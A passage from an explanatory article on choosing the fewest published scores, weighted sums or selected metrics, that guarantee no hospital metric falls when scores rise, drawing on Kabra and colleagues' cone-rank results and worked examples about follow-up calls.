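Rolf and colleagues applied the rule to 39,817 YouTube videos. They based profit on view counts and welfare on a prediction of whether a video promoted a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy with the most engagement, they estimated that giving up 0.1 percent of engagement would raise average video quality by 1.1 percent. At α = 0.8, where the policy already favoured quality, raising quality by a further 0.3 percent would reduce engagement by 5.2 percent. An agency that fixed its weights without seeing this curve could easily miss large quality gains that require little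 loss of engagement, or give up a lot of engagement for a small gain. The estimates come from existing data, and the only check against human labels relied on the same 541 videos used to train the conspiracy predictor, which probably made the results look better than they were.

The method can fail badly when predictions are poor. In a second experiment, Rolf and colleagues chose which abalone, a kind of shellfish, to harvest, and treated harvesting older animals as better for welfare. Models trained on only 33 animals still produced a useful range of trade-offs. With 16 animals, the welfare predictions were so inaccurate that giving them any weight reduced welfare.

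## When is a second score needed, and when are two enough?

A single weighted sum can meet the optimality objective, but the improvement objective usually requires more than one. How many an agency needs depends on how its metrics change together, and simple geometry gives the exact number.

### Describing each metric by how it responds

Suppose a hospital phones patients after they go home. An agency tracks three daily averages: calls to all patients (f₁), calls to surgical patients (f₂) and calls to other patients (f₃). If staff make two more calls a day to surgical patients and one fewer to the others, the movement direction is (1, 2, −1).

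There are three metrics, but the changes in f₁ and f₂ determine the change in f₃, since f₃ = f₁ − f₂. The dimension of variation, r, is therefore 2, and two numbers describe any move. Let c₁ be the change in f₁ and c₂ the change in f₂. The metrics then change by

f₁: 1 × c₁ + 0 × c₂
f₂: 0 × c₁ + 1 × c₂
f₃: 1 × c₁ − 1 × c₂.

The multipliers in each line form that metric's response vector, which is (1, 0) for f₁, (0, 1) for f₂ and (1, −1) for f₃. In general, a response vector has r numbers, one for each independent direction in which profiles can vary. An agency can use any r independent directions to describe the moves, and its choice changes the vectors but not the number of scores it needs.

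The response vector of a weighted sum of metrics is the same weighted sum of the metrics' vectors. For instance, the average of f₂ and f₃ is always half the total number of calls, so its vector is (½, 0). A given move changes a weighted sum by the same amount from any starting profile.

If we draw the vectors as arrows from a common origin, f₁ points right, f₂ points straight up, and f₃ points diagonally down to the right. Their cone contains every weighted sum of the three vectors with non-negative weights. This cone is a 135-degree wedge. f₂ and f₃ lie along its edges, and f₁ lies inside because f₁ = f₂ + f₃.

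### The enclosure test

Kabra and colleagues show that weighted sums meet the improvement objective if every metric's vector is a non-negative combination of the scores' vectors, meaning that the cone of the scores' vectors encloses the cone of the metrics' vectors. Under a mild condition on the attainable set, this enclosure is also necessary.

Publishing f₂ and f₃ is enough. The change in f₁, the only unpublished metric, is the sum of the changes in f₂ and f₃, so f₁ cannot fall unless at least one of them does. The same holds for any metric whose vector is a non-negative combination of the scores' vectors.

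Publishing f₁ and f₂ fails because the cone of their two arrows is the upper right quarter of the plane, and the arrow for f₃ points below it. A hospital that makes one more call in total and two more to surgical patients raises both scores but makes one fewer call to everyone else. Publishing f₁ and f₃ also fails, since gains of 1 in f₁ and 2 in f₃ lower f₂ by 1. The agency should publish the two parts, f₂ and f₃, and leave out the total, even though the total seems the natural headline figure.

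A direction that lowers a metric without lowering any score exists exactly when the metric's vector lies outside the scores' cone, which is the set of non-negative combinations of the scores' vectors. This follows from Farkas' theorem, which appears in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Motzkin transposition theorem*.

The hospital must also be able to move in that direction, so the attainable set must satisfy a condition: it must have an interior within its own dimension. This means that from at least one attainable profile, a hospital can move at least a short distance in every direction of variation. On a line segment, any point except the two ends is such a profile. Kabra and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for percentages. Isolated profiles, such as the earlier (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3), violate it, so the test can overstate how many scores they need.

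Overlooking a relation between metrics can lead to more scores than necessary, but it does not break the guarantee. For example, an agency that did not notice that f₃ = f₁ − f₂ would treat all three metrics as free to vary and publish all three, when two scores would be enough.

### Two metrics on a line

The simplest cases have two metrics and only one direction of variation. For survival from pneumonia and COVID-19, the earlier pair that rises and falls together, Kabra and colleagues use attainable profiles that satisfy

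−f₁ + 2f₂ = 1,

with f₁ between −1 and 1. Write Δ for a change in a metric. Every move then satisfies −Δf₁ + 2Δf₂ = 0, so a gain of 1 in f₂ always comes with a gain of 2 in f₁. With r = 1, response vectors are single numbers, here 2 and 1. Their cone consists of zero and all the positive numbers, and any one positive number generates it, which is why either metric can serve as the score.

The agency still has to avoid some weighted sums. The sum −f₁ + 2f₂ has a response of zero and always equals 1, so a hospital could get worse on both metrics without its score changing.

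The second example pairs pneumonia survival, f₁, with antibiotic restraint, f₂. The attainable profiles satisfy

−f₁ − 2f₂ = 1,

so every move satisfies Δf₁ + 2Δf₂ = 0. The paper describes the moves by −f₁ + 2f₂ = 0 instead, which is a misprint that repeats the equation from the COVID-19 example. If it were right, the two metrics would rise together and one score would be enough. The response vectors in the paper, 2 and −1, fit the corrected equation, f₁ + 2f₂ = 0. A gain of 2 in survival costs 1 in restraint.

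The cone of 2 and −1 is the whole number line, because positive multiples of 2 cover one side of zero and positive multiples of −1 cover the other. A single score covers only one side, so the agency needs two scores that respond in opposite directions. The obvious choice is to publish both metrics.

Two metrics that vary independently also require two scores. In this case r = 2, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no single vector generates both. An agency with exactly two varying metrics can use one score only if the metrics rise together in an exact linear relation.

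### Totals that can never change

A cone is pointed if zero is the only vector it contains along with its opposite. The positive half of the number line is pointed, but the whole line is not, since it contains both 2 and −2.

A cone is non-pointed when some weighted total of the metrics, with non-negative weights, can never change. In the antibiotics example, that total is f₁ + 2f₂, which is always −1.

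To see why, suppose the cone contains a vector and its opposite. Each is a non-negative combination of the metrics' vectors, and the two combinations add to zero. If the agency applies the combined weights to the metrics, it gets a total with a response of zero, which no move can change. Conversely, if a total never changes, the vector of any metric with a positive weight in it points opposite to the weighted sum of the other metrics' vectors, so the cone contains a vector and its opposite.

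This assumes that the agency has first dropped any metric that never varies. A constant metric is, on its own, a total that cannot change, but it involves no trade-off and needs no protection because it cannot fall.

A fixed budget is the typical cause of a non-pointed cone. Suppose the hospital's staff always make 30 follow-up calls a day and divide them among surgical, medical and maternity patients. If the agency's three metrics are the numbers of calls to each group, they always add up to 30, so more calls to one group mean fewer to another.

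By Gordan's theorem, in the same Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, either some non-negative weighted total never changes or some direction raises every metric at once, but not both. An agency can therefore check for pointedness without drawing anything, by asking whether any change in practice would improve all its varying metrics together. In the example where f₃ = f₁ − f₂, one extra call to a surgical patient and one to another patient would improve them all, but no change would if the agency had 30 calls to share out.

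A spending limit alone does not fix a total. If the staff sometimes make only 25 of a possible 30 calls, the total can change, and a hospital making 25 calls can raise all three metrics. The cone is then pointed, but r rises from 2 to 3, so the agency needs three scores whether or not the total is fixed.

### Counting scores when r is 1 or 2

Kabra and colleagues work through the small cases. The table gives the fewest scores that meet the improvement objective. These counts apply when the attainable set has an interior within its own dimension and constant metrics are left out.

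| r | Can one move raise every metric? | Shape of the cone | Weighted sums | Selected metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Half-line | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | No | Line | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | Wedge | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | No | Half-plane | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | No | Whole plane | 3 | 3 or 4 |

An agency needs at least r scores. With fewer, there are too few equations to determine a move, so some move changes the metrics without changing any score. Either that move or its reverse lowers a metric while the published scores stay the same. So one score can be enough only when r = 1, and two only when r is 1 or 2.

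When r = 1, each metric's response is a single number. Any one metric can serve as the score if all these numbers have the same sign; otherwise the agency needs two scores, one metric of each sign. Even 52 metrics would therefore need at most two scores if they all moved along a single line.

### Two scores for any number of metrics

When r = 2 and some move raises every metric, all the arrows fit inside a wedge narrower than 180 degrees. Every arrow is then a weighted sum of the two along the wedge's edges, with no negative weights, so the agency can publish only those two metrics, however many there are in total.

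Suppose a hospital can separately adjust how much nursing and how much diagnostic testing it provides, and four metrics depend on these amounts. The numbers below are invented.

| Metric | Change per extra unit of nursing | Change per extra unit of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2 | 1 |
| Restraint | 0 | 3 |
| Patients who avoid a fall | 1 | 0 |
| Comfort | 3 | −1 |

One extra unit of each raises all four metrics, so the cone is pointed. The arrow for restraint points straight up and the one for comfort points slightly below the horizontal, with the other two in between, so restraint and comfort are the metrics to publish. The change in survival is 5/9 of the change in restraint plus 2/3 of the change in comfort, so survival cannot drop unless restraint or comfort drops. For the falls metric, the fractions are 1/9 and 1/3.

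A metric's value as a published score depends here on how sharply it conflicts with the others, which may have little to do with its importance. Many agencies would rather publish survival and restraint, because survival matters most. A hospital could then cut one unit of nursing and add two units of testing. Survival would stay the same and restraint would rise by 6, but comfort would drop by 5 and avoidance of falls by 1. An agency that finds it absurd to leave out survival can add it as a third score, since an extra score only enlarges the scores' cone and cannot break the guarantee.

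Averaging the metrics in pairs does not protect every metric. If the agency published the average of survival and restraint and the average of comfort and avoidance of falls, a hospital could add two units of nursing and cut one unit of testing. This would leave the first average unchanged and raise the second by 4.5, but restraint would fall by 3. The arrow for an average lies between the arrows of the metrics that go into it, so averaging narrows the scores' cone and leaves the edge metrics outside it. Without negative weights, the agency has to publish each edge metric by itself or combine it only with metrics whose arrows point the same way. Negative weights would allow a cone wider than the metrics' own, but the agency would still need two scores.

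### When two scores fail

Two scores are enough for the first way of counting follow-up calls but not for the second, although both have three metrics, one equation relating them and r = 2. In the first, f₃ = f₁ − f₂. In the second, f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the calls to surgical, medical and maternity patients, and their total is fixed at 30, so f₃ = 30 − f₁ − f₂.

With the fixed total, the response vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which surround the origin. If the agency publishes f₁ and f₂, gains of 1 on each lower f₃ by 2. Every other pair of weighted sums also fails, whatever the signs of the weights. For any pair, some move changes the metrics but leaves the first score unchanged, and either that move or its reverse doesn't lower the second score. Because the total is fixed, both moves lower at least one metric. The agency therefore has to publish three scores, and the three metrics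 themselves will do.

A fixed total may also leave some metrics out. Suppose the hospital divides 30 calls between surgical and medical patients, and the agency's third metric, staff vaccination, varies freely. The arrows for the two kinds of call point in opposite directions and the arrow for vaccination points to one side, so together they generate a half-plane. Two arrows can generate at most a line or a wedge narrower than a half-plane, so the agency again needs three scores. According to a theorem in *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (Mondal, Han and colleagues, 2026), vectors generate the whole space exactly when some combination of them with strictly positive weights is zero. The agency's cone is therefore the whole plane if every varying metric has a positive weight in some fixed total, and a half-plane if at least one metric has a positive weight in none.

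The choice between publishing existing metrics and combining them can matter only on the whole plane. Suppose the hospital has two separate budgets. One team divides a fixed number of calls between surgical and medical patients, and another divides a fixed number of vaccine doses between patients and staff. If the agency publishes only existing metrics, it needs all four: surgical calls, medical calls, patient doses and staff doses. If it left out medical calls, for example, the hospital could move five calls from medical to surgical patients without lowering any published number.

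Weighted sums reduce the number of scores to three: surgical calls, patient doses, and the sum of medical calls and staff doses. Moving five calls from medical to surgical patients now lowers the third score by 5. The reduction is of doubtful value because an agency would struggle to explain a score that adds phone calls to vaccine doses.

A classical theorem by Chandler Davis, restated by Mondal and colleagues, limits how many vectors such a case can require. If vectors generate a whole space of dimension n and none is superfluous, there are between n + 1 and 2n of them, so a plane requires three or four. The smallest number corresponds to one shared budget, and the largest to separate trade-offs between opposite vectors. Four such vectors in a plane always form two opposite pairs, a fact that Zhang (2026) uses in *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression*.

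An agency therefore needs to publish four metrics only if all its metrics lie along two such trade-offs. Adding a metric can even reduce the number it needs to publish. If the agency also measured total services to patients as surgical calls plus patient doses, it could publish that total, medical calls and staff doses, and leave out surgical calls and patient doses.

When the cone is non-pointed, publishing selected metrics does not always take more scores than using monotone weighted sums, although Kabra and colleagues remark that it does. In their own small cases, both approaches take two scores when the cone is a line and three when it is a half-plane.

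With three directions of variation, two scores are never enough, and an agency that publishes only existing metrics may need far more than three. Hare and Song (2015) show in *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* that a set of vectors in which none is a non-negative combination of the others can have at most two members on a line and four in a plane, but any number in three dimensions. Their example takes any number of points on a circle and gives each a third coordinate of 1. If these are the metrics' response vectors, a move in the third direction raises every metric equally, so the cone is pointed. But no metric is a non-negative combination of the others, so any metric the agency left out could fall while all the published ones held steady or rose.

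## How are the fewest scores found when there are many metrics?

An agency can find its scores by drawing arrows when there are one or two directions of variation, but it has to calculate them when there are more. In Kabra and colleagues' procedure, the agency first finds r independent directions of variation and writes down each metric's response vector. It then chooses response vectors for the scores and works out which weights on the metrics produce them. Every step except choosing the scores' vectors is routine linear algebra. The number of vectors to choose depends on what form the scores may take.

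### Three ranks for three kinds of score

The improvement objective requires the cone of the scores' vectors to contain the cone of the metrics' vectors. Kabra and colleagues define a number, which they call a matrix rank, for each of the three restrictions on a score.

- ConeSubsetRank is the smallest number of the metrics' own vectors that generate the metrics' whole cone. It applies when the agency publishes selected metrics.
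- ConeGeneratingRank is the smallest number of vectors, of any kind, that generate exactly the metrics' cone. It applies to monotone weighted sums.
- ConeRank is the smallest number of vectors whose cone encloses the metrics' cone, even if it is larger. It applies to weighted sums with any signs.

If the scores are monotone, their cone must equal the metrics' cone. A score whose vector lay outside the metrics' cone would not be monotone, because some move would lower that score without lowering any metric. The scores' cone therefore lies inside the metrics' cone, and the improvement objective requires it to cover all of that cone.

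Each definition allows more choices than the one before, so ConeSubsetRank ≥ ConeGeneratingRank ≥ ConeRank. All three are at least r.

Kabra and colleagues prove that these numbers of scores are enough for every attainable set. If the attainable set has an interior within its own dimension, that many scores are also necessary.

### Four scores or three

The paper's main example has four metrics that satisfy

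f₁ + f₃ = f₂ + f₄.

This equation can arise in data on follow-up calls. Suppose an agency records a hospital's average weekly calls to surgical patients (f₁) and medical patients (f₃), who together make up all its patients. It also records the average number of calls on weekdays (f₂) and at weekends (f₄). Every call counts once by patient and once by day, so the total across patient groups equals the total across days. The four metrics can therefore vary in only three independent directions.

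An agency that publishes selected metrics has to publish all four. If it left out f₁, a hospital could lower f₁ without lowering any published metric by phoning one fewer surgical patient and one more medical patient on the same day. A similar swap could lower any of the other metrics if the agency left that one out instead.

Combining the metrics does not reduce the number of scores needed if the scores must be monotone. To ensure that improving the scores improves f₁, the agency needs scores whose vectors, multiplied by non-negative weights, add up to f₁'s vector. Each of those vectors must lie in the metrics' cone. But f₁'s vector lies along an edge of the cone, so vectors in the cone can add up to it only if they all point in the same direction as f₁. One score must therefore be a multiple of f₁, apart from a constant, and the same is true for each of the other three metrics.

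With negative weights, three scores are enough. Kabra and colleagues give these:

S₁ = (3f₁ + 3f₂ − f₃ − f₄)/4
S₂ = (3f₁ − 3f₂ − f₃ + 5f₄)/4
S₃ = (−3f₁ + 3f₂ + 5f₃ − f₄)/4.

To check that they protect every metric, it is enough to write each metric as a combination of scores with no negative weights:

f₁ = (2S₁ + S₂)/3
f₂ = (2S₁ + S₃)/3
f₃ = (S₂ + 2S₃)/3
f₄ = (2S₂ + S₃)/3.

For example, 2S₁ + S₂ equals (9f₁ + 3f₂ − 3f₃ + 3f₄)/4. Since f₂ + f₄ = f₁ + f₃, this simplifies to 3f₁. Calls to surgical patients therefore cannot fall unless S₁ or S₂ falls. The other three lines give the same guarantee for the other metrics.

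The drawback is that scores can fall when a hospital improves. The table shows what happens when a hospital makes one extra call a week and changes nothing else.

| Extra call | Change in S₁ | Change in S₂ | Change in S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical patient, weekday | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgical patient, weekend | +0.5 | +2 | −1 |
| Medical patient, weekday | +0.5 | −1 | +2 |
| Medical patient, weekend | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |

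Every extra call raises two metrics and lowers none, but three of the four kinds of call lower a score. For example, an extra weekend call to a medical patient raises f₃ and f₄ by 1 each but lowers S₁ by ½. If all three scores hold steady, a patient can still be sure that no metric has fallen, but a score can now drop even when nothing has got worse. Managers who wanted to avoid any drop in a score would therefore have a reason not to make the call.

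However the agency rewrites the formula for S₁, at least one of f₃ and f₄ has a negative weight. The agency can add any multiple of f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ without changing the score, since that expression is always zero, but the weights on f₃ and f₄ still add up to −½. Any other set of three scores would also include at least one that isn't monotone, because of the proof that monotone designs need four.

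Allowing signed weights can save many more scores than one. If 52 metrics had response vectors evenly spaced around a circular cone in three dimensions, an agency would need 52 monotone scores but only three scores with signed weights. I expect most agencies would still reject those three, because hospitals and patients could not easily tell what a change in one of them meant.

### Calculating the scores when no total is fixed

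The procedure first drops any metric that never varies, then tests whether the cone is pointed. Kabra and colleagues do this with a linear program, a problem that asks for numbers satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly. If w₁, …, w_m are the vectors of the m metrics, the test looks for weights λ₁, …, λ_m such that

λ₁w₁ + … + λ_m w_m = 0, every λᵢ ≥ 0, and λ₁ + … + λ_m = 1.

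The last condition rules out the trivial solution in which every weight is zero. A solution gives the weights of a total that can never change, so the cone is non-pointed. If there is no solution, the cone is pointed.

For a pointed cone, the agency can find ConeSubsetRank by removing redundant metrics. For each metric in turn, it uses another linear program to check whether the metric's vector is a non-negative combination of the remaining vectors. If so, it removes the metric. In the earlier example with nursing and diagnostic testing, this removes survival and avoidance of falls, leaving restraint and comfort.

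The agency has to remove metrics one at a time. If two metrics always rise in proportion, each is redundant while the other remains, but removing both at once could leave them unprotected. One pass through the list is enough, because a metric that the others can't replace still can't be replaced after more of them are removed. For 52 metrics, this means solving 52 small linear programs.

The order of removal may change which metrics remain, but not how many. Kabra and colleagues prove that any two irreducible selections that generate the same pointed cone differ only in the lengths of their vectors. These vectors lie along the cone's edges, and any set that generates the cone must include one for each edge. ConeGeneratingRank therefore equals ConeSubsetRank whenever the cone is pointed. In that case, an agency that insists on monotone scores gains nothing by combining metrics and might as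 well publish the metrics themselves.

ConeRank requires a different construction. Since the cone is pointed, some move raises every metric. The agency rescales the metrics' vectors so that this move raises them all by the same amount, which places their tips on a flat surface of dimension r − 1, one less than the cone's. It then encloses the tips in a simplex, the shape with the fewest corners for its dimension, such as a triangle in a plane or a tetrahedron in space. The simplex has r corners, and the vectors to those corners are the vectors of r scores.

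In the example of the calls, the response vectors are half of

f₁: (1, 1, 1)
f₂: (1, −1, 1)
f₃: (1, −1, −1)
f₄: (1, 1, −1).

All four have the same leading coordinate, so their tips already lie in one plane, at the corners of a square. The other two coordinates give the corners' positions, again halved. Kabra and colleagues enclose this square in a triangle whose corners, at (0, 2), (3, −1) and (−3, −1) on the same scale, give S₁, S₂ and S₃. The square's corner for f₁, at (1, 1), lies on the side of the triangle between S₁ and S₂, so f₁ is a combination of those two scores alone.

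Any enclosing triangle gives three scores, but a loose one makes their side effects worse. The paper's general method, which it describes as crude, draws a sphere around the tips and then a regular simplex around the sphere. For the calls, this gives a regular triangle around the circle through the square's corners. If one corner of the triangle points in the same direction as S₁, the matching score falls by about 0.91 after an extra weekend call to a medical patient, compared with 0.5 for S₁. Both scores rise by 1 when every metric rises by 1, so the comparison is fair. An agency that did want signed weights should look for a tight simplex instead of accepting the first one it finds.

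Once the agency has the scores' vectors, it needs the weights. Z is the table of the metrics' vectors, and V is the table of the scores' vectors. If the directions of variation are perpendicular and of unit length, one set of weights is A = VZᵀ, so the weight of a score on a metric is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For S₁ and f₁, this is (1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 1)/4, or ¾.

This formula can produce unnecessary negative weights. In the example where restraint falls by 1 whenever survival rises by 2, it turns plain survival into 0.8 times survival minus 0.4 times restraint. Both versions always change by the same amount, but only plain survival is fit to publish. The agency can avoid the problem for selected metrics by publishing the metrics it chose, and for monotone sums by using a linear program to find non-negative weights.

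### Splitting off the fixed totals

When the cone is non-pointed, Kabra and colleagues split it into two parts. The first is the largest linear subspace inside the cone, which has dimension ℓ and contains every vector in the cone whose opposite is also in the cone. The second is a pointed cone at right angles to that subspace.

The linear program that tests for pointedness also finds the split. Every metric with a positive weight in the solution belongs to the subspace. The agency sets these metrics aside and subtracts from each remaining vector its component in the subspace found so far. It then repeats the test, because one solution may reveal a fixed budget for phone calls but miss another for vaccine doses. When the linear program has no solution, the remaining vectors generate the pointed part.

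In the earlier example, a hospital divides 30 calls between surgical and medical patients, while staff vaccination varies freely. The linear program gives each kind of call a weight of ½. These two metrics generate a line, so ℓ is 1, and the remaining metric, vaccination, forms the pointed part.

In general, weighted sums need ℓ + 1 scores for the subspace. The agency can take ℓ perpendicular directions within it and add one vector that points opposite to their sum. For monotone scores it then adds one score for each edge of the pointed part. With signed weights it can enclose the pointed part instead, which takes r − ℓ scores, so the total is

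(ℓ + 1) + (r − ℓ) = r + 1.

No design can use fewer scores. If r vectors span all r dimensions, none is a combination of the others, so they generate a pointed cone, which cannot contain a non-pointed one. ConeRank is therefore r for a pointed cone and r + 1 for a non-pointed one, no matter how many metrics there are. A single linear program determines which case applies.

This problem is easy because the enclosing vectors can have negative entries. Kabra and colleagues compare ConeRank with non-negative rank, which matters when analysts factor a table of non-negative numbers into smaller non-negative tables. That task also involves enclosing a cone, but the enclosing vectors cannot have negative entries. When r is above 2, deciding whether r such vectors are enough is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

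### When selecting metrics costs more than combining them

The split also shows how many extra scores an agency needs if it publishes only existing metrics. The pointed part requires the same number of selected metrics as monotone sums, so any difference comes from the subspace. Weighted sums need ℓ + 1 scores there, while selected metrics need between ℓ + 1 and 2ℓ, so selection adds at most ℓ − 1 scores.

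Kabra and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight metrics that vary in five directions. Four form two opposite pairs in a plane, like the separate budgets for calls and vaccine doses. The other four have the same square cone as the calls by patient and by day. An agency that selects metrics has to publish all eight. With monotone sums, it needs only seven scores, because three cover the plane instead of four. Signed weights would reduce the total to six, since r is 5 and the cone is non-pointed.

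If ℓ is 1, the largest possible difference is zero, so the line and the half-plane need equally many scores either way. In general, selection requires more scores exactly when no ℓ + 1 of the metrics generate the subspace.

These results mostly favor an agency that values simple scores. Publishing the plain metrics requires no extra scores when no total is fixed, and few extra scores when few independent totals are fixed. The agency can greatly reduce the number of scores only by giving up monotonicity.

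### A search that can take too long

Finding the best selection can still be difficult. With a pointed cone, the agency can remove redundant metrics in any order, but with fixed totals the order can affect how many remain. Suppose the agency also measures total services to patients at the earlier hospital, which has separate fixed budgets for calls and vaccine doses. If the agency first removes that total, none of the other four metrics is redundant, so four remain. If it first removes surgical calls, it can also remove patient doses, which leaves three.

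To be sure of the minimum, Kabra and colleagues search through subsets of the metrics in the subspace, starting with subsets of size ℓ + 1 and going no further than size 2ℓ. *A Short Proof on the Cardinality of Maximal Positive Bases* (2010) gives a simple argument for this upper limit, based on linear programming. For each subset, they check that the vectors span the subspace and that the negative of their sum is in their cone. A subset that passes both tests generates the whole subspace.

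The number of subsets grows very quickly. If 52 metrics all lay in a subspace of dimension 10, there would be about 60 billion subsets of size 11 and 126 trillion of size 20. The paper's bound on the running time contains the factor m^O(ℓ), whose exponent grows in proportion to ℓ. For selected metrics, the algorithm is therefore polynomial-time only if ℓ stays below a fixed limit, although the paper's introduction describes the algorithms as polynomial-time. The algorithms for ConeGeneratingRank and ConeRank are polynomial-time without this condition.

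A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in every case, because selecting metrics includes a well-known hard problem about networks. For example, each metric might be the number of nurses in one ward minus the number in another. Each metric can then be drawn as an arrow from the ward it subtracts to the ward it adds. The metrics along any route add up to the number of nurses in the last ward minus the number in the first. So if a route of published arrows leads from the start of an unpublished arrow to its end, the unpublished metric is the sum of the published metrics along that route and cannot fall unless one of them does.

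Without such a route, the metric is unprotected. A hospital could add one nurse to the ward where the missing arrow starts and one to every ward reachable from there along published arrows. No published arrow leads out of this group of wards, so no published metric falls, but the unpublished metric drops by 1.

The agency's task is therefore to keep as few arrows as possible while preserving every route. Khuller, Raghavachari and Young, in *Approximating the Minimum Equivalent Digraph*, describe this problem as NP-hard in general but solvable in polynomial time when the arrows form no loops. The metrics around a loop have a fixed total of zero, and a network without loops has a pointed cone. *Positive controllability of networks under relative actuation* (2017) states that, at the opposite extreme, arrows connect every point of a network to every other exactly when their cone contains every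 vector whose entries add up to zero.

In such a fully connected network of n wards, every ward needs at least one outgoing arrow, so the agency must keep at least n arrows. Hajiaghayi and Yun note in *Breaking the 3/2 Barrier for Minimum Strongly Connected Spanning Subgraphs* (2026) that n arrows are enough only if a single loop can visit every ward once. Deciding whether such a loop exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

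An agency can avoid the search if it accepts some unnecessary scores. Removing redundant metrics in any order leaves at most 2ℓ in the subspace, and the minimum is at least ℓ + 1, so the agency publishes fewer than twice as many as it must. Two methods guarantee a result closer to the minimum, but only for metrics that are differences along arrows. Khuller and colleagues repeatedly find a long loop, keep its arrows and merge its points into one, which leaves at most about 1.64 times the minimum. Hajiaghayi and Yun reduce the factor to just under 1.5, though the difference from 1.5 is far too small to matter to an agency.

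### Meeting both objectives at once

An agency that uses monotone scores can also meet the optimality objective without adding more scores. Kabra and colleagues prove this for all monotone scores, not just weighted sums.

Let S be monotone and meet the improvement objective, and let f* be Pareto-optimal in the scores. Then no attainable profile dominates f*. If some attainable profile f did, monotonicity would give S(f) ≥ S(f*). S(f) and S(f*) could not be equal, because the improvement objective would then also give f* ≥ f, making the two profiles the same. So f would have at least one higher score than f* and none lower, which contradicts the Pareto-optimality of f* in the scores.

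The paper's results for all the combinations are as follows.

| Form of the scores | Improvement | Optimality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected metrics | ConeSubsetRank | r | ConeSubsetRank |
| Monotone weighted sums | ConeGeneratingRank | 1 | ConeGeneratingRank |
| Weighted sums with any signs | ConeRank | 1 | ConeGeneratingRank |

Kabra and colleagues say in their introduction that they fully determine the minimum for every combination, but two entries are only upper limits. One is the r for selected metrics, which can be far too high, as the disc and diamond examples showed. The other is for signed weights under both objectives. In that case, the agency needs at least ConeRank scores, because improvement alone requires that many, and ConeGeneratingRank scores are enough, because a monotone design meets both objectives. The paper does not determine where the minimum lies between these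 two numbers.

For the calls by patient and by day, the fewest scores needed is either three or four. The number depends on the limits that the hospital faces, so the response vectors alone are not enough to determine it.

Suppose a hospital's only limit is 40 calls a week in total. The scores S₁, S₂ and S₃ then meet both objectives. A hospital below the limit could raise all three scores by adding equal numbers of weekday calls to surgical patients and weekend calls to medical patients, so its profile is not Pareto-optimal in the scores. The profile of a hospital at the limit is always Pareto-optimal in the metrics, because any profile that dominated it would require more calls.

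Now suppose the hospital can make up to 20 calls to each group of patients and up to 20 in each part of the week. The only Pareto-optimal profile has 20 on every metric. But if the hospital phones 20 surgical patients on weekdays and nobody else, its S₁ is 30, higher than that of any other attainable profile, so its profile is Pareto-optimal in the scores. Adding 20 weekend calls to medical patients would give the best possible profile but lower S₁ to 20.

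No other set of three scores works under these limits. At least one score would not be monotone, so some improvement in the metrics would lower it. A hospital with 20 on every metric could then raise that score by undoing a little of that improvement. Other profiles would therefore have the highest value of that score, and at least one of them would be Pareto-optimal in the scores but not in the metrics. The agency would have to publish four scores, which could be the four metrics themselves.

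## Can the guarantees be empty or fragile?

The improvement objective applies only to moves in which no score falls. An agency can therefore meet it by choosing scores so that every possible move lowers at least one.

### Scores that reward nothing

Suppose the agency publishes two scores, g(f) and −g(f), where g is any formula that gives every attainable profile a different number, such as the code that interleaves the metrics' digits. Whenever a hospital's profile changes, one score rises and the other falls by the same amount. Both scores can avoid falling only if the profile stays the same, so the improvement objective holds with two scores, however many metrics there are. But when a hospital improves on both metrics, from (60, 60) to (70, 70), its first score rises from 6600 to 7700 and its second falls from −6600 to −7700.

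A set of r + 1 weighted sums can always do the same. The agency picks r weighted sums that together determine the profile, then adds a score equal to minus their total. For two metrics that vary freely, it could publish survival, restraint, and minus their sum. These three scores always add up to zero, so none can rise unless another falls. Kabra and colleagues use this construction to cover metrics with fixed totals. It does no harm there, because any change in those metrics lowers one of them anyway.

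Counting scores does not always reveal that a design is empty. The hospital that divides 30 calls between surgical and medical patients, while its staff vaccination varies freely, can meet the improvement objective with the fewest scores either by publishing the three metrics or by publishing surgical calls, vaccination, and minus the sum of the two. Vaccinating more staff raises one score and lowers none under the first design, but it lowers the third score under the second.

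Adding the optimality objective rules out some empty designs, but not all. When the agency publishes g and −g, no profile has better scores than any other, so every attainable profile is Pareto-optimal in the scores. The design then fails the optimality objective if any attainable profile dominates another. But suppose each metric can take any value from 0 to 100 inclusive. The agency can rescale g to lie between 0 and 1 and give the profile with 100 on every metric the scores (2, 2). That profile has higher values on both scores than every other profile and also dominates them all, so both objectives hold. Two scores would be enough for 52 metrics, but a hospital that went from 40 to 99 on every metric would still have one of its scores fall.

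The trick also works when there are several Pareto-optimal profiles, as long as the list of attainable profiles is finite. The agency numbers the Pareto-optimal profiles 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives number i the scores

(i + ½, ½ − i).

It then assigns each dominated profile to one Pareto-optimal profile that dominates it, and gives it the scores

(i + t, −i − t),

with a different t between 0 and 0.4 for each. Both objectives hold, but each dominated profile has only one move that lowers no score. Among the five hospitals in the first example, let A, B and C be numbers 1, 2 and 3, and assign D to C with t = 0.2. A hospital that moves from D to B gains 2 points of survival and 5 of restraint, while its first score falls from 3.2 to 2.5.

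Monotonicity rules out all of these designs wherever a hospital can improve. If a monotone score meets the improvement objective, then

S(f') ≥ S(f) exactly when f' ≥ f.

If a hospital improves some metrics without worsening any, none of its scores will fall, and at least one must rise, because unchanged scores would mean unchanged metrics. Kabra and colleagues treat monotonicity as a restriction on the formula, but much of the guarantee's practical value depends on it.

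Monotonicity offers no protection where no attainable profile dominates another. For example, when a hospital has exactly 30 calls to divide among three groups of patients, publishing the scores g and −g is monotone only because no division of the calls dominates another. This pair also meets both objectives, with one score fewer than weighted sums need. Publishing the number of calls to each of the three groups would still be far more useful to patients.

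### Monotone formulas that are not weighted sums

A theorem by Zitzler and colleagues shows that no monotone formula can honestly reduce the number of scores when the metrics can take every combination of values. Order theory gives a short proof that needs only a few profiles and extends to other cases.

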